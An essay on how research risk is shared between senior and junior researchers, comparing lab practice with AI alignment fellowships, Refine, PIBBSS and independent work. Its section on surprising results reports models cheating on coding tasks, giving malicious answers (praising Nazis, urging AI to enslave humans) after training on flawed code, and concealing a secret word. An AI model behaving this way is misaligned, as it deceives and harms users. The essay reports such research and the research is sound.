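Bardsley concludes that managers who ignore the difficulty of monitoring will choose projects that are too risky, which also counts somewhat against long shots in general. This applies most to a head office far from the laboratory and less to a professor who is in the room, though a professor with thirty people and a full travel schedule may be more like the head office.

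### The student has only one thesis

The obvious objection is that only the lab head's risk is spread across several projects. *Critical reflections of postgraduate researchers on a collaborative interdisciplinary research project* makes this point from the students' perspective. Senior academics may spend only a few days a month on such a project and have several others under way. If it fails, they can describe the failure as a learning experience in a brief annual report. It is probably the doctoral students' only project.

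Physics careers follow a similar pattern. The physicists studied in *Search strategies along the academic lifecycle* began working on several problem areas at once only after their PhDs. Students are therefore the least diversified people in a lab, at the stage when they have the least to fall back on.

Lab heads' first reply is that they don't give the worst risks to students. In a Dutch geosciences group that Franssen and colleagues studied, postdocs worked on the riskier parts of large grants. Doctoral students did time-consuming work that was less likely to fail, because they had to finish a dissertation. This protects students, but it passes the risk to people who need a permanent job soon. A senior life-science postdoc quoted in *Unsustainable Growth, Hyper-Competition, and Worth in Life Science Research* said the pressure in choosing a project rises with each step up the career ladder.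 The postdoc planned projects from the start around what would go into a paper.

Another reply is that the head can remove much of the risk before any junior researcher joins. Franssen and colleagues interviewed a mathematics professor who wanted to count the solutions of certain equations by a new method. A funder rejected the first proposal in 2000. The professor set the project aside for two years, then worked on it until there was good evidence that the method would succeed, and won a grant that paid for three postdocs and three doctoral students. The professor's question for anyone proposing risky research was "why didn't you try harder to show that it will work?" This reply works by making the juniors' projects safer. The professor had already done the uncertain part, so the project was no longer much of a long shot when they joined.

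Some heads choose projects that will have some value even if the bold idea fails. In the study by Rushforth and colleagues, the head of the other group, which worked on immunology, hired a trainee doctor for a four-year PhD on a very rare form of childhood arthritis. Promising results could lead to a larger line of basic research, and even without them the work would be useful to patients, which the medical centre had begun to value. Rushforth and colleagues call it a "low-risk option". The trainee planned to return to specialist training afterwards, so an undistinguished publication record would have harmed their career less than that of someone who wanted their own laboratory.

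Students can also share the risk. *Implementing Course‐Based Undergraduate Research Experiences in Microscopy Education* describes an undergraduate course in which 18 students choose between low-, medium- and high-risk parts of one project. In 2022 a high-risk group's work failed, so its members joined the medium-risk group and supplied more data for a combined project that led to a publication. A doctoral lab could likewise promise anyone whose long shot fails a place on a colleague's successful project. This would give them less protection, because doctoral students, unlike undergraduates on a course, usually need to be first author.

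Defenders also point to what students learn from attempting something hard. Tlsty thinks risky projects teach young researchers to lead a field. Students may also pick up their supervisor's attitude to risk, a possibility that *Risk in science* (Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström, 2026) examined among Swedish life scientists. These lessons help students who stay in research more than those whose failed projects have ended their chance of staying.

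Whether a head does any of these things depends partly on how much one student's outcome matters to the lab. According to *Survival strategies for choosing the right postdoc position*, a Nobel laureate cares much less about a postdoc's first paper in a top journal than a new group leader does, since it may be the laureate's seventeenth. The new leader's interests and the postdoc's are "almost perfectly aligned", though new labs can also be tense and prone to micromanagement. The portfolio works best for the head of a large group, who loses the least when any one student fails. A promise made at the start, such as a safe second project or a guaranteed extra year, therefore protects a student in a large group better than the head's good intentions do.

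## The case for learning inside a mentor's agenda: AI alignment fellowships

An alignment fellow whose project goes wrong has a few weeks to find another, while a doctoral student may have a year or two. Most fellowships therefore start fellows on a problem from an experienced researcher's agenda, one the researcher already thinks is worth solving. Supporters see this as an apprenticeship in which juniors learn to do research on someone else's problem and choose their own later, when they are likely to choose better.

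They start by arguing that a newcomer's idea is often bad because somebody has already tried it, because the newcomer has misunderstood what the field wants to achieve, or because they haven't run enough experiments to know how AI models behave. Intelligence makes up for little of this. A junior researcher can spend three months finding out that an approach doesn't work when a mentor could have said so at the first meeting. Such a project had almost no chance from the start, and an experienced person could have seen that, so it doesn't count as a long shot.

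If a newcomer has ten ideas, nine of them hopeless and one with a 10% chance of success, picking one at random gives a 1% chance of success. A mentor who can rule out five of the hopeless ideas doubles that to 2%, and one who can rule out all nine raises it to 10%. Hard work alone would help the newcomer much less. But a mentor who rules out the one good idea, because it looks as odd as the others, reduces the chance to zero. Much of the disagreement about fellowships is about how often mentors make that mistake.

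Supporters also think people learn this judgement by working closely with someone who has it. MATS, a nonprofit that runs fellowships in AI alignment, security and governance, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that research taste is perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. A fellow can develop it by proposing the next experiment, hearing the mentor object and working out why, week after week. A junior researcher who takes an idea from a senior researcher's list and pursues it alone learns much less, because they don't see the reasoning behind the choice.

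Deferring to a senior researcher's judgement is supposed to be temporary. One version of the advice is to defer for about three years and then trust your own intuitions. Pierce's early years at Bell Labs suggest that many beginners would welcome a senior's guidance.

### From application to extension

MATS (Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars) planned its Summer 2026 programme for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, more than in any earlier round. Applicants first apply to broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory, or policy and governance. Those who get through then apply to streams within those tracks. A stream is one or more mentors with a shared research agenda, and MATS compares applying to one to applying to PhD supervisors. Depending on the stream, applicants may have to do interviews, coding assessments or work tests, or submit writing samples. They don't need experience in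 AI safety.

The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks, usually full time, in Berkeley or London. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a MATS staff member who helps them plan and get past obstacles. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. For the ten-week round that finished on 4 December 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, as well as housing, meals and travel.

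Fellows who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of recent applicants have got one. In spring 2024, extensions lasted only four months and applicants had to raise the money themselves, usually from one of two grant-makers. They also needed a good research plan and their mentor's endorsement. MATS accepted 36 of the 50 who applied.

An hour of advice a week is mentoring, but an endorsement that helps a fellow get another six months is closer to sponsorship, because the mentor is putting their reputation behind an unfinished project. Fellows are protected both by the mentor's reputation and by MATS, which provides the money and the office. The stipend doesn't depend on results, so a fellow can fail during the main phase without losing income.

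Some MATS fellows have gone on to work independently. MATS quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, as saying that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS." An apprenticeship should lead to that kind of independence, but mentors didn't expect it of most fellows. Mentors who assessed 56 fellows from the winter of 2023–24 for MATS thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a leading conference and 16% could found a new research organisation. The mentors had chosen and trained the fellows they were assessing, and their opinions don't show what the fellows went on to do.

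It is also unclear how much of the alumni's success is due to the fellowship. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an essay that audits several programmes, calls MATS one of the most transparent but notes that 46% of alumni answered its survey and that there was no comparison group. About 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and they might well have entered the field anyway. The essay reports no known measurement of how many would have.

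### Who chooses the project

MATS streams differ considerably in how much say the fellow gets. In one stream, which builds tests of how well AI systems defend computer networks, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. In the agent foundations stream, which studies when people can justifiably trust AI systems, mentor Abram Demski explains where his own research stands, hears what interests each fellow, and aims to settle on a topic by the second week.

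At the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit seeking a mathematical explanation of how neural networks behave, fellow and mentor choose the fellow's projects together, taking into account the centre's goals and the fellow's preferences. Most fellows work on more than one project during their stay, which protects them in much the same way as Tlsty's rule of two projects for each postdoc.

The "megastream" is a large group of mentors who share one application. It opens with a session at which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects, and fellows can pitch ideas too. Fellows have about a week to try out projects and look for early problems before listing their preferences. They receive their projects in the second week. Whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor and has the final word on its important milestones.

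Anthropic runs a similar four-month fellowship. Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose a project and shape it with their mentors, within the company's research priorities. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows don't need a PhD or published papers, and each has about $15,000 a month for computing. The programme has become somewhat less top-down, at least on paper. Anthropic first announced it as a six-month fellowship in which mentors would lead the projects.

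A fellow's unusual idea has almost no chance if mentors assign the direction. At a pitch session the fellow can propose it, but has about a week to interest a mentor while dozens of established researchers promote their own ideas. Fellows have the most influence when they negotiate the project with a mentor, although they usually got into the stream by sharing the mentor's interests. MATS has generally not accepted people without a mentor, unlike Refine, a short-lived programme for newcomers whose ideas lay outside the existing agendas.

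A mentor's problem has the advantage that somebody already wants the answer. One Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreak after seeing only a handful of examples. According to Anthropic, the method became a key component of the safeguards it uses when it releases its more dangerous models. Gilliam would recognise the mentor's agenda as a narrow fence, but the fellow has much less freedom within it than a Bell Labs researcher had, and for months rather than decades.

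### Whether a long shot fits into a few months

Fellows have strong reasons to want a paper. Anthropic originally aimed for every fellow to finish with a first-author or co-first-author paper. In a posting for its May and July 2026 cohorts, Anthropic wrote that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. By the autumn, it reported that over 65% had published work from the fellowship. The second figure covers more people, some of whom had only recently finished, so the two don't necessarily show a decline.

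Publication rates this high limit how many of the projects can be long shots. If ordinary projects led to a paper 90% of the time and long shots 10% of the time, a publication rate of 65% would mean about three projects in ten were long shots, and a rate of 80% would mean one in eight. The real share could be larger, since a long shot that fails may still yield a paper about something smaller. It could also be close to zero, if ordinary projects fail more than 10% of the time.

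MATS fellows are under similar pressure. Work in the megastream usually leads to a first-author or joint first-author paper. About 75% of the fellows in the spring 2024 extension published a conference paper, a blog post or code. Conference deadlines served as milestones. The most important was for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, on 22 May, seven weeks after the extension began. Several fellows said they had only started to build momentum during the main ten weeks and needed the extension to finish.

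Some fellows valued the extension for its freedom. Sara Price thought it was the most valuable part of MATS because it was less structured and left more time to explore independently. But fellows get the extension only after convincing a mentor that their work from the first ten weeks is worth continuing, so it helps long shots that show early promise more than those that don't.

Fellows also have to think about finding a job. Five months after the extension, 3 of the 18 fellows who replied to a survey were unemployed. A third were doing independent research, and MATS could find no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. That was in 2024, and prospects may have improved since, at least for Anthropic's fellows, more than 35% of whom have joined the company. Still, anyone who expects to be looking for work in a few months has good reason to avoid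 a project with a one-in-ten chance of success. At least one MATS mentor, who found most of the projects at a symposium shallow, has tried choosing fellows who would be content to sit and think for the whole programme without producing anything for a CV.

Fellowships may suit long shots better than they appear to, because many alignment experiments are cheap and fast. A fellow who can test an idea in two weeks could try five during a ten-week programme, and the megastream's trial week already allows a little of this. This approach would favour bold experiments over bold theories, since a new theory of how agents reason can't be tested in two weeks.

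Employers in alignment also care a lot about what mentors think. MATS's interviewees said that having worked with a candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, was much better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. If a mentor says a fellow's failure was bad luck, that may count for more than a professor's word would in another field, because alignment is small enough that the employer may know the mentor well enough to believe it.

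A mentor may not know a fellow well, since many mentors see a fellow for only an hour or two a week. The interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. A mentor's reference could therefore protect a fellow who worked hard on the mentor's long shot better than it would one who wants recognition for choosing their own.

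### Where some surprising results came from

Emergent misalignment is the best-known surprising result of 2025 from a paper co-authored by a fellow. The researchers trained GPT-4o, the model then behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that had undisclosed security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In some, it praised Nazis or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. MATS lists the paper among its Winter 2025 cohort's research and names Daniel Tan as the fellow. His co-authors included Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and Owain Evans, its founder.

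The team found this by accident. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, Betley says they had trained the models for an earlier project on whether a model can describe habits it has picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the team asked the model to rate the security of its code out of 100, and it answered 15. They then asked it to rate its own alignment, and it answered 40. Evans recalled thinking that perhaps it really was misaligned and that they should look into it. Betley mentioned the result to his wife, Anna Sztyber-Betley, a computer scientist in Warsaw, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, and the alarming answers appeared only when they tried harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

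The idea came out of conversations between Betley, Sztyber-Betley and Evans about an oddly low score. Quanta doesn't describe Tan's part. The trained model and the unusual question came from Evans's research agenda, the study of self-knowledge in models. Evans was also the senior person who thought the score worth pursuing. His backing was modest, mainly time and a willingness to be distracted, but the project couldn't have happened without it.

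It would have looked like a long shot to most people if someone had proposed it in advance. Evans told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he knew of no theory that predicted the effect. His group also ran a small survey asking people to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it. A mentor who judged pitches by how likely they were to work would probably have turned this one down. Researchers at Imperial College London soon produced the same effect with bad medical advice, and Anthropic found it after a more realistic training process in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks.

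Subliminal learning is harder to trace to one person. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on them develops the same preference, even after researchers filter out numbers with suspicious associations. The effect is strongest when both models derive from the same original. This matters because developers often train one model on another's output and may hope that filtering will remove bad traits. Anthropic lists the discovery among its fellows' projects, and Evans describes the paper as his group's, so the fellows had two possible sponsors. Anthropic credits the fellows without saying who suggested the experiment. Its mentors normally pitch ideas that fellows then shape, so the credit doesn't establish whether the idea was the fellows' own.

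Evans was more specific about who led another 2025 project, activation oracles, which trains a language model to explain in words what is going on inside a model. He said that Adam Karvonen did. In one test the oracle could sometimes help recover a secret word that a model was avoiding, but it produced fluent sentences whatever its input, and some of them were false. Evans's group published the work because they thought the idea was worth developing, and researchers elsewhere have since reduced the errors. This looks more like a deliberate long shot than emergent misalignment does, because a senior researcher put his name to a method that only partly worked.

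### Too little deference or too much

Some people in the field worried that programmes like MATS were filling it with newcomers who were either naive or too ready to agree with their mentors. Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two directors, responded in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (2023). He thinks MATS can fail in two opposite ways. If newcomers don't learn how experts think, the field fills with overconfident people who repeat basic mistakes, so MATS selects fellows partly for their ability to absorb a mentor's way of thinking. But if all fellows just adopt that way of thinking, nobody questions the existing approaches, so MATS also wants them to examine their assumptions and argue with each other.

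MATS tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should understand a mentor's view thoroughly but don't have to accept it. In 2023, one month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a plan that named the danger they wanted to reduce and explained how their project would help. The programme put fellows from different streams together in housing and discussion groups, and invited seminar speakers who disagreed with one another. Several fellows changed mentors when their interests diverged.

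The plan is probably the most useful of these, because a fellow who has merely accepted the mentor's reasons will have trouble writing them down convincingly. But in the winter of 2023–24, former MATS fellows marked the plans, and they may have shared many of the same assumptions. Being able to change mentors also matters, because it gives a fellow something like the second chance Thompson and Ritchie had at Bell Labs when one director refused to sign for their computer.

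One critic thought Kidd's post conflated two complaints that need opposite solutions. The critic argued that much of the naivety comes from newcomers learning from each other instead of from experienced people, so the problem is too little deference. In the critic's view, anyone who believes the field is making progress should also believe it has people worth learning from, at least at first. The critic wanted more mentors who are willing to teach and don't worry that deference is harmful.

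Kidd and the critic disagree most about the effect of peers. Fellows spend far more time with one another than with their mentors, which Kidd sees as a safeguard and the critic sees as a way for bad ideas to spread. Who is right probably depends on what the peers know. A physicist and a statistician from different streams might each notice something the other's mentor had missed. Two beginners who have just finished the same introductory course have less to offer each other, and at the time MATS expected its fellows to know the material of one particular course.

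The opposite worry is that a fast track can hide mistakes in widely held beliefs. A newcomer who notices a fact that doesn't fit the accepted view is less likely to pursue it if a mentor has already supplied a plausible explanation, so a mistaken belief can survive longer. Prestigious programmes make this worse by attracting the most able newcomers, which leaves fewer of them outside to notice such mistakes. The person who raised this worry conceded that the risk may be acceptable as long as enough good researchers avoid the fast track.

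In the emergent misalignment work, the team checked why the model rated its own alignment low, although they could easily have assumed that it had noticed its code was bad. They were working within an established agenda, with its founder involved, which suggests that an agenda needn't stop people from noticing unexpected results. Noticing may have been unusually easy in this case because the agenda was about surprising things that models report about themselves. An observation that threatened the agenda itself would be a harder test. In other sciences, researchers have tried to measure the general pattern through topic overlap, or how far a junior's research subjects coincide with the mentor's.

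### Which agendas fellows join

Fellows' projects have tended to cluster around a few subjects. In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of MATS fellows' presentations featured interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. MATS decided this was too much, so for Winter 2025 it reduced interpretability's share and made more room for other subjects, such as evaluations, which test how models behave and what they can do.

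The newest figures suggest that this had an effect. At the symposium for the Winter 2026 programme, which had 87 fellows and more than 50 mentors, MATS (2026) sorted the posters into six categories. Interpretability was still the largest, with 17 of the 54 posters, or 31%. The drop from 52% may be partly an artefact, because the earlier figure counted presentations that "featured" interpretability, even if they were mainly about something else. Governance and strategy had 8 posters, evaluations 6 and security 4. Another 6 were on agency, the most theoretical category, with projects on topics such as how an agent might come to distrust its own future decisions. Any slow, speculative work at the symposium was probably in that category.

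MATS changes the mixture mostly by choosing mentors. For Winter 2025, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS took about 40 mentors and 80 fellows. It also set up an independent advisory board to help with the selection, in what it calls a "chain of trust". Before any fellow meets a mentor, the board's taste has therefore already had a large influence on what fellows can work on. This arrangement should be good at keeping out weak mentors, but it is probably worse at admitting someone with a strange agenda whom nobody on the board has worked with, although a board that wanted variety could look for such people.

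A single mistaken premise is less likely to sink every project in a programme with 50 mentors than in the group of a professor with ten students. MATS can spread its fellows over dozens of agendas without any mentor having to leave their speciality. The benefit is smaller if the agendas share hidden assumptions, as Dung and Mai suspected the main safety techniques do. Most of the Winter 2026 posters, for instance, relied on the assumption that we can learn something about later, more capable language models from experiments on present-day ones.

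### Too few people to learn from

An apprenticeship needs experienced people with time to teach, and MATS's interviews suggest that alignment doesn't have enough of them. The evidence is impressions from 23 conversations, not a measurement of the shortage. MATS also picked the organisations and, because its business is training people, has an interest in the conclusion. Still, the interviewees, who did the hiring, described the same problem. Money was often available, but each senior researcher could supervise only so many juniors before the quality of supervision fell.

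Organisations respond by hiring people who need hardly any supervision, which shuts out juniors who would become good with a year or two of help. Fellowships relieve some of the pressure by letting employers watch a candidate for a few months, but they draw on the same small group of seniors. Neel Nanda, who leads a popular interpretability stream, has mentored about 60 MATS fellows. He has presumably become good at supervising, but he can't have given each fellow the kind of attention Davisson gave Germer.

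For now, most technical employers want "iterators", the study's term for people who can run experiments quickly within an established agenda. MATS thinks the field might gain more in the long run from "connectors", who can set new agendas. Most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI does more of the day-to-day experiments. Interviewees also found that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools because they could spot badly designed code, while juniors often accepted what the tools produced.

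If they are right, skill at carrying out somebody else's experiments will soon be worth less, and the best argument for fellowships is that they teach judgement. It isn't obvious that fellowships are organised to do this. Arthur Conmy, another MATS mentor in interpretability, writes that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work fast from scratch, so he gives speed a lot of weight when he chooses fellows. That is a sensible way to get good papers out of ten weeks, but it leaves the steering largely to the mentor, and steering is what fellows most need to learn. Fellows can learn a good deal by watching if the mentor explains the decisions and sometimes lets them make the wrong one.

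Interviewees made one suggestion that would discourage long shots and another that would encourage them. Some wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research. Nobody would attempt anything risky in four weeks. Others wanted mentors to write a standard evaluation of each departing fellow, with separate comments on research taste, speed, communication and independence. A fellow whose project had failed could then leave with written evidence that it had been a good choice.

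## The case for juniors working without a sponsor

A junior researcher working within a sponsor's agenda can pursue a long shot only if the sponsor thinks it is worth pursuing. People who would rather juniors had no sponsor object to this condition. Sponsors reject many bad ideas, but also some good ones that look bad to anyone who shares their assumptions. They eventually see the bad ideas they approved fail in public, but they have little chance of learning that they are too strict, because the good ideas they rejected produce no results to prove them wrong.

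Having many possible sponsors helps a junior less when those sponsors judge ideas alike. Suppose a junior can take an odd idea to five senior researchers, each with a 20% chance of liking it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is 67%. If they trained together and always agree, it is 20%, and four of the five meetings are wasted. Juniors also don't propose ideas they expect seniors to refuse, and outsiders to some life-science fields seem to have waited until a leading scientist died before entering.

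The loss matters most where the seniors have no good answer. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, thinks this is true of alignment. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core*, he argues that newcomers defer by default, often on background questions they haven't noticed, and can go for years without examining an assumption that decides what they work on. The most important problems are also hard to explain, so they attract less money and fewer mentors.

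Funders' own account suggests that juniors with speculative new ideas struggle to get money. For *Talent needs in technical AI safety* (2024), Kidd and three colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 people in the field. Funders of independent researchers told them they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. In the comments, Benson-Tilsen described the kind of applicant he thought the system turned away, a bright young person who wants to spend three years on the problem from scratch and asks for a year's salary with a review at the end. Few such people apply because they expect to be refused, which lets funders believe few exist.

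Another commenter thought the most useful research would come from someone trying a simple experiment, getting an odd result and following it up. Evans's group found emergent misalignment in roughly this way, while working within an established agenda. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this works if researchers are studying the right objects, but he doesn't think today's language models are minds, or close enough to the systems he fears. The main disagreement is probably over whether experiments on current models teach us about later ones. If they do, surprising results will keep correcting senior researchers' taste, and their filtering of projects will do limited damage. If they don't, a whole generation of mentors could approve only work that misses the real problem.

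### Refine

Adam Shimi, a researcher at the London AI safety company Conjecture, tried to do without the filter. In *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argued for far more variety in conceptual research, the study of what the alignment problem is and what a solution would look like. No existing approach seemed to him to offer a full solution. He also thought that discoveries in confusing subjects tend to come from many partial attempts that reveal different evidence, and seldom from one genius.

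He saw three obstacles. Almost every route into conceptual work, including MATS, relied on mentors who passed on their way of seeing the problem along with their skills, which made it hard to explore a very different approach afterwards. Many people also wrongly believed that newcomers had to know all the literature, or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning, before starting. Those who started alone got almost no feedback because they didn't know any researchers to ask.

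His answer was Refine, which ran from August to October 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, funded it, and the five participants received a stipend, travel and housing. They spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how people come to know things about alignment. For the next ten weeks they came up with ideas, discussed them and wrote them up. Each discussion covered an idea's assumptions, flaws and interesting points. If nobody could see a good way to extend the idea, its author wrote it up briefly and started on another.

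No participant had a mentor whose agenda they were meant to extend. Shimi acted as a "generalist mentor", who was supposed to see the value and the faults in almost any approach. He advised on everything and had no stake in anyone's topic, so he was not a sponsor in the usual sense.

Established researchers still had some influence on the participants. Before the programme, participants read five posts on alignment, all by established researchers. Five such researchers, two of whom had written posts on the reading list, had also agreed to look at some of the results and say whether they found them exciting. Participants who wanted to continue then had to apply for grants or jobs. Refine postponed the need for senior approval by three months, which gave odd ideas time to develop before anyone could reject them.

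Shimi reported the outcome a few weeks after the programme ended, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. He had wanted to create researchers with "their own radically different agendas", and he scored the programme 0 out of 5 on that measure. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, the work of recruiting and supporting other researchers, and the last wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

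Shimi thought his first mistake was where he had advertised. Refine recruited through the websites and chat groups of the effective altruism and rationalist communities, which already supplied much of the alignment field, so it was never going to find a linguist or a sociologist. His second mistake was in how he selected people. He needed people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could bear the emotional and material strain of working independently, produced their own ideas, and changed their minds when they were wrong. Most of the five did well on these criteria, but each fell short on at least one.

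He also regretted spending so much of the sessions on two of his own frameworks. He thought he should have set more exercises, had participants attack models of alignment early on, and given them a broad survey of the state of the art. The survey has a drawback, because the better newcomers know what the field thinks, the more likely they are to think it too. Benson-Tilsen's advice is to learn what others have found out while doubting their background conclusions. He warns that people who set out to question everything usually ask the easiest question and miss what a more experienced researcher is trying to tell them. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow, especially in twelve weeks.

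Shimi also came to doubt the goal. Training people to find new directions, he wrote, leaves the next generation to work out what has to be done. He thought that was defensible if the problem's deadline was distant or the person doing the training had no ideas of their own. But he had his own line of research and thought he was worse at field-building than most people who did it, so he planned no second cohort. These are reasons for him to spend his time differently, and they have little bearing on whether newcomers need sponsors.

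### What five participants can show

Joe Collman, who had talked to Shimi about the programme, thought it had gone better than Shimi did. In *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, he called it "a bit harsh" to count only genuinely new directions, since even a programme that did everything right would rarely produce one, and most of its successes would be variations on existing approaches. Benson-Tilsen suggested asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on the way to a promising direction. Both thought three months was too short.

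The arithmetic supports Collman. If each participant had a 10% chance of arriving at a radically different agenda, all five would fail 59% of the time. Even at 30%, they would all fail one time in six. The result is strong evidence only against success rates near a half or above, so it should discourage anyone who hoped that most able newcomers would invent an agenda if left alone for three months. It can't distinguish a programme that works for one person in ten, which would be very good for long shots, from one that never works. At the 10% rate, Shimi would have needed 29 participants, or about six cohorts, for a 95% chance of at least one success. He would also have needed to know what similar people did under ordinary mentors.

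He also made his count very early. Tamsin Leake, one of the five, later founded Orthogonal, which does theoretical alignment research. Leake wrote in *Orthogonal* that the organisation largely shared MIRI's view of the risk from AI, so it may not count as radically different. Another participant, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, co-founded Timaeus a year after Refine. Timaeus based its research on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models learn (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023, *Announcing Timaeus*). In June 2026 most of its leaders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to form a nonprofit called Sequent, which Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 461* as having a portfolio of under-resourced bets.

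Someone counting in 2026 might therefore give Refine one or two successes out of five, though how much credit it deserves for them is a separate question. Jesse Hoogland, who also founded Timaeus, had been through MATS, and Sequent names Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post, as a pioneer of the theory's use in alignment. The newcomers helped to build an organisation around an unfashionable idea, but they did so alongside more senior people.

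### Raising money alone

Refine's participants at least had an income. Ronak Mehta tried something unusual without a programme behind him. He had a PhD in machine learning, a year's experience at a start-up and a MATS fellowship when he left his job in 2024. He and Jacques Thibodeau founded Coordinal Research to build a system that would take a request such as "replicate this result with one change", run the experiments and return a report. They aimed to automate safety research sooner than other kinds of AI research.

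In the postmortem published by Coordinal Research, Mehta writes that he spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications, all of which failed. Decisions took about six months, with no contact in the meantime, while he spent $5,000 a month of his own money. An investor who had already turned the team down then reconsidered, and they raised $125,000. More than half of a sum like that goes to computing and contractors, he writes, and the rest won't pay two people in the San Francisco Bay Area for more than six months. He also parted from two co-founders.

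Early in 2026 he made a last attempt. He spent about $30,000 on computing and in a month roughly tripled his system's average score on RE-Bench, a test of how well AI does research engineering. But a friend who tried the user-facing version couldn't work out how to use it. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field, discussed a budget of $1 million with him and declined in April, citing his lack of research experience. By then he was burnt out and had decided to stop.

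Mehta needed approval as much as any fellow does, but from people who saw his applications and not his daily work. He thinks nonprofit funders select for research credentials and bets that people already agree on, and that investors in AI safety mostly want security products. He also thinks small grants may do harm, because they keep people going without paying for enough to finish the job. He wanted six to twelve months at a time without having to think about money, which a sponsor with a budget can provide.

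He blames himself for much of it. He tried to do three jobs at once and rarely thought anything was ready to show, so he built for months without outside feedback. He also refused to estimate how much his work would reduce the risk from AI, because he thought such numbers were meaningless. Mehta added later that one potential funder had declined for that reason, and that giving an estimate would probably have been worth the compromise. An interested senior colleague might have corrected all of this within weeks.

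Coordinal might have failed anyway, because AI companies kept releasing tools that did what Mehta's did. It was also closer to a software company than to a new theory of alignment, and a theorist would need far less computing. But a theorist would face the same long waits and the same demand for a track record, with no benchmark score to show a funder.

### Outsiders with mentors

PIBBSS, a fellowship for people who study intelligent behaviour in natural and social systems, also looked for ideas outside the field in the summer of 2022, but it provided mentors. It paired 20 fellows with 14 experienced alignment researchers for 12 weeks and paid $3,000 a month. About five fellows were philosophers, and the others came mainly from neuroscience, physics, biology and economics. Before the fellowship began, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk.

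In its review of the summer, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress on promising research. The organisers were judging their own programme, and by a much easier standard than the one Shimi used when he counted zero successes at Refine. PIBBSS might also have scored close to zero by Shimi's standard, and Refine would have had several successes by PIBBSS's.

Of the ten mentors who filled in the survey, six said that mentoring had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it had been about as good. One of the main benefits they named was new perspectives on their own research. Their fellows had already trained in a discipline and knew things the mentors didn't, which gave them a kind of independence that a recent graduate lacks. In one summer, even a mentor who approves of the topic can't easily change how a biologist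 thinks about evolution.

PIBBSS found that fellows with little research experience had a harder time and needed more structure, and it decided to be more cautious about accepting people without graduate-level experience. That weighs against leaving juniors to themselves. It also found that fellows with academic careers to protect tended to aim for papers when a quick forum post would have spread the idea sooner, so juniors without a sponsor can still have other senior people's opinions to consider.

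PIBBSS considered running part of a later programme with fewer mentors or none, mainly because mentors were scarce. Research managers, other fellows and junior AI researchers would have taken over some of the mentors' work. The organisers thought this would be hard to do well.

### Support without a say over the topic

Supporters of sponsorship can argue that these people needed more help. Refine's participants would have benefited from better teaching, PIBBSS's least experienced fellows from more structure, and Mehta from a salary and an early critic. Kidd likewise wrote in the comments on the MATS report that, even with much more money to give away, he wasn't sure he would offer young researchers no-questions-asked stipends for one to three years if they lacked adequate mentorship, useful feedback and access to the most advanced models.

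The independents accept most of that list, but argue that none of it requires the helper to choose the topic. A funder can pay a salary, an office can provide colleagues, and an experienced critic can explain why an idea won't work without being able to stop the work. Shimi's generalist mentor was one attempt at this. Benson-Tilsen would pay newcomers for one to four years of fresh investigation. He admits that this is expensive and that most would get nowhere, but thinks people usually notice fairly quickly when that happens.

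Kidd suggested that an exploratory PhD already offers this, with several years of funding and, if the supervisor is relaxed, a free choice of topic. Benson-Tilsen doubted that many supervisors would be relaxed enough. He knew about a dozen professors on one list of academics interested in AI safety, and guessed that one or two of them would happily support truly exploratory work. Collman could recommend three or four from the list, provided they agreed to the aims at the start and didn't insist on publications. Benson-Tilsen wanted funders to state in writing that the money was for new approaches to the core problems and that journals and conferences couldn't judge whether the work had succeeded. A student could show this statement to a supervisor who wanted a paper.

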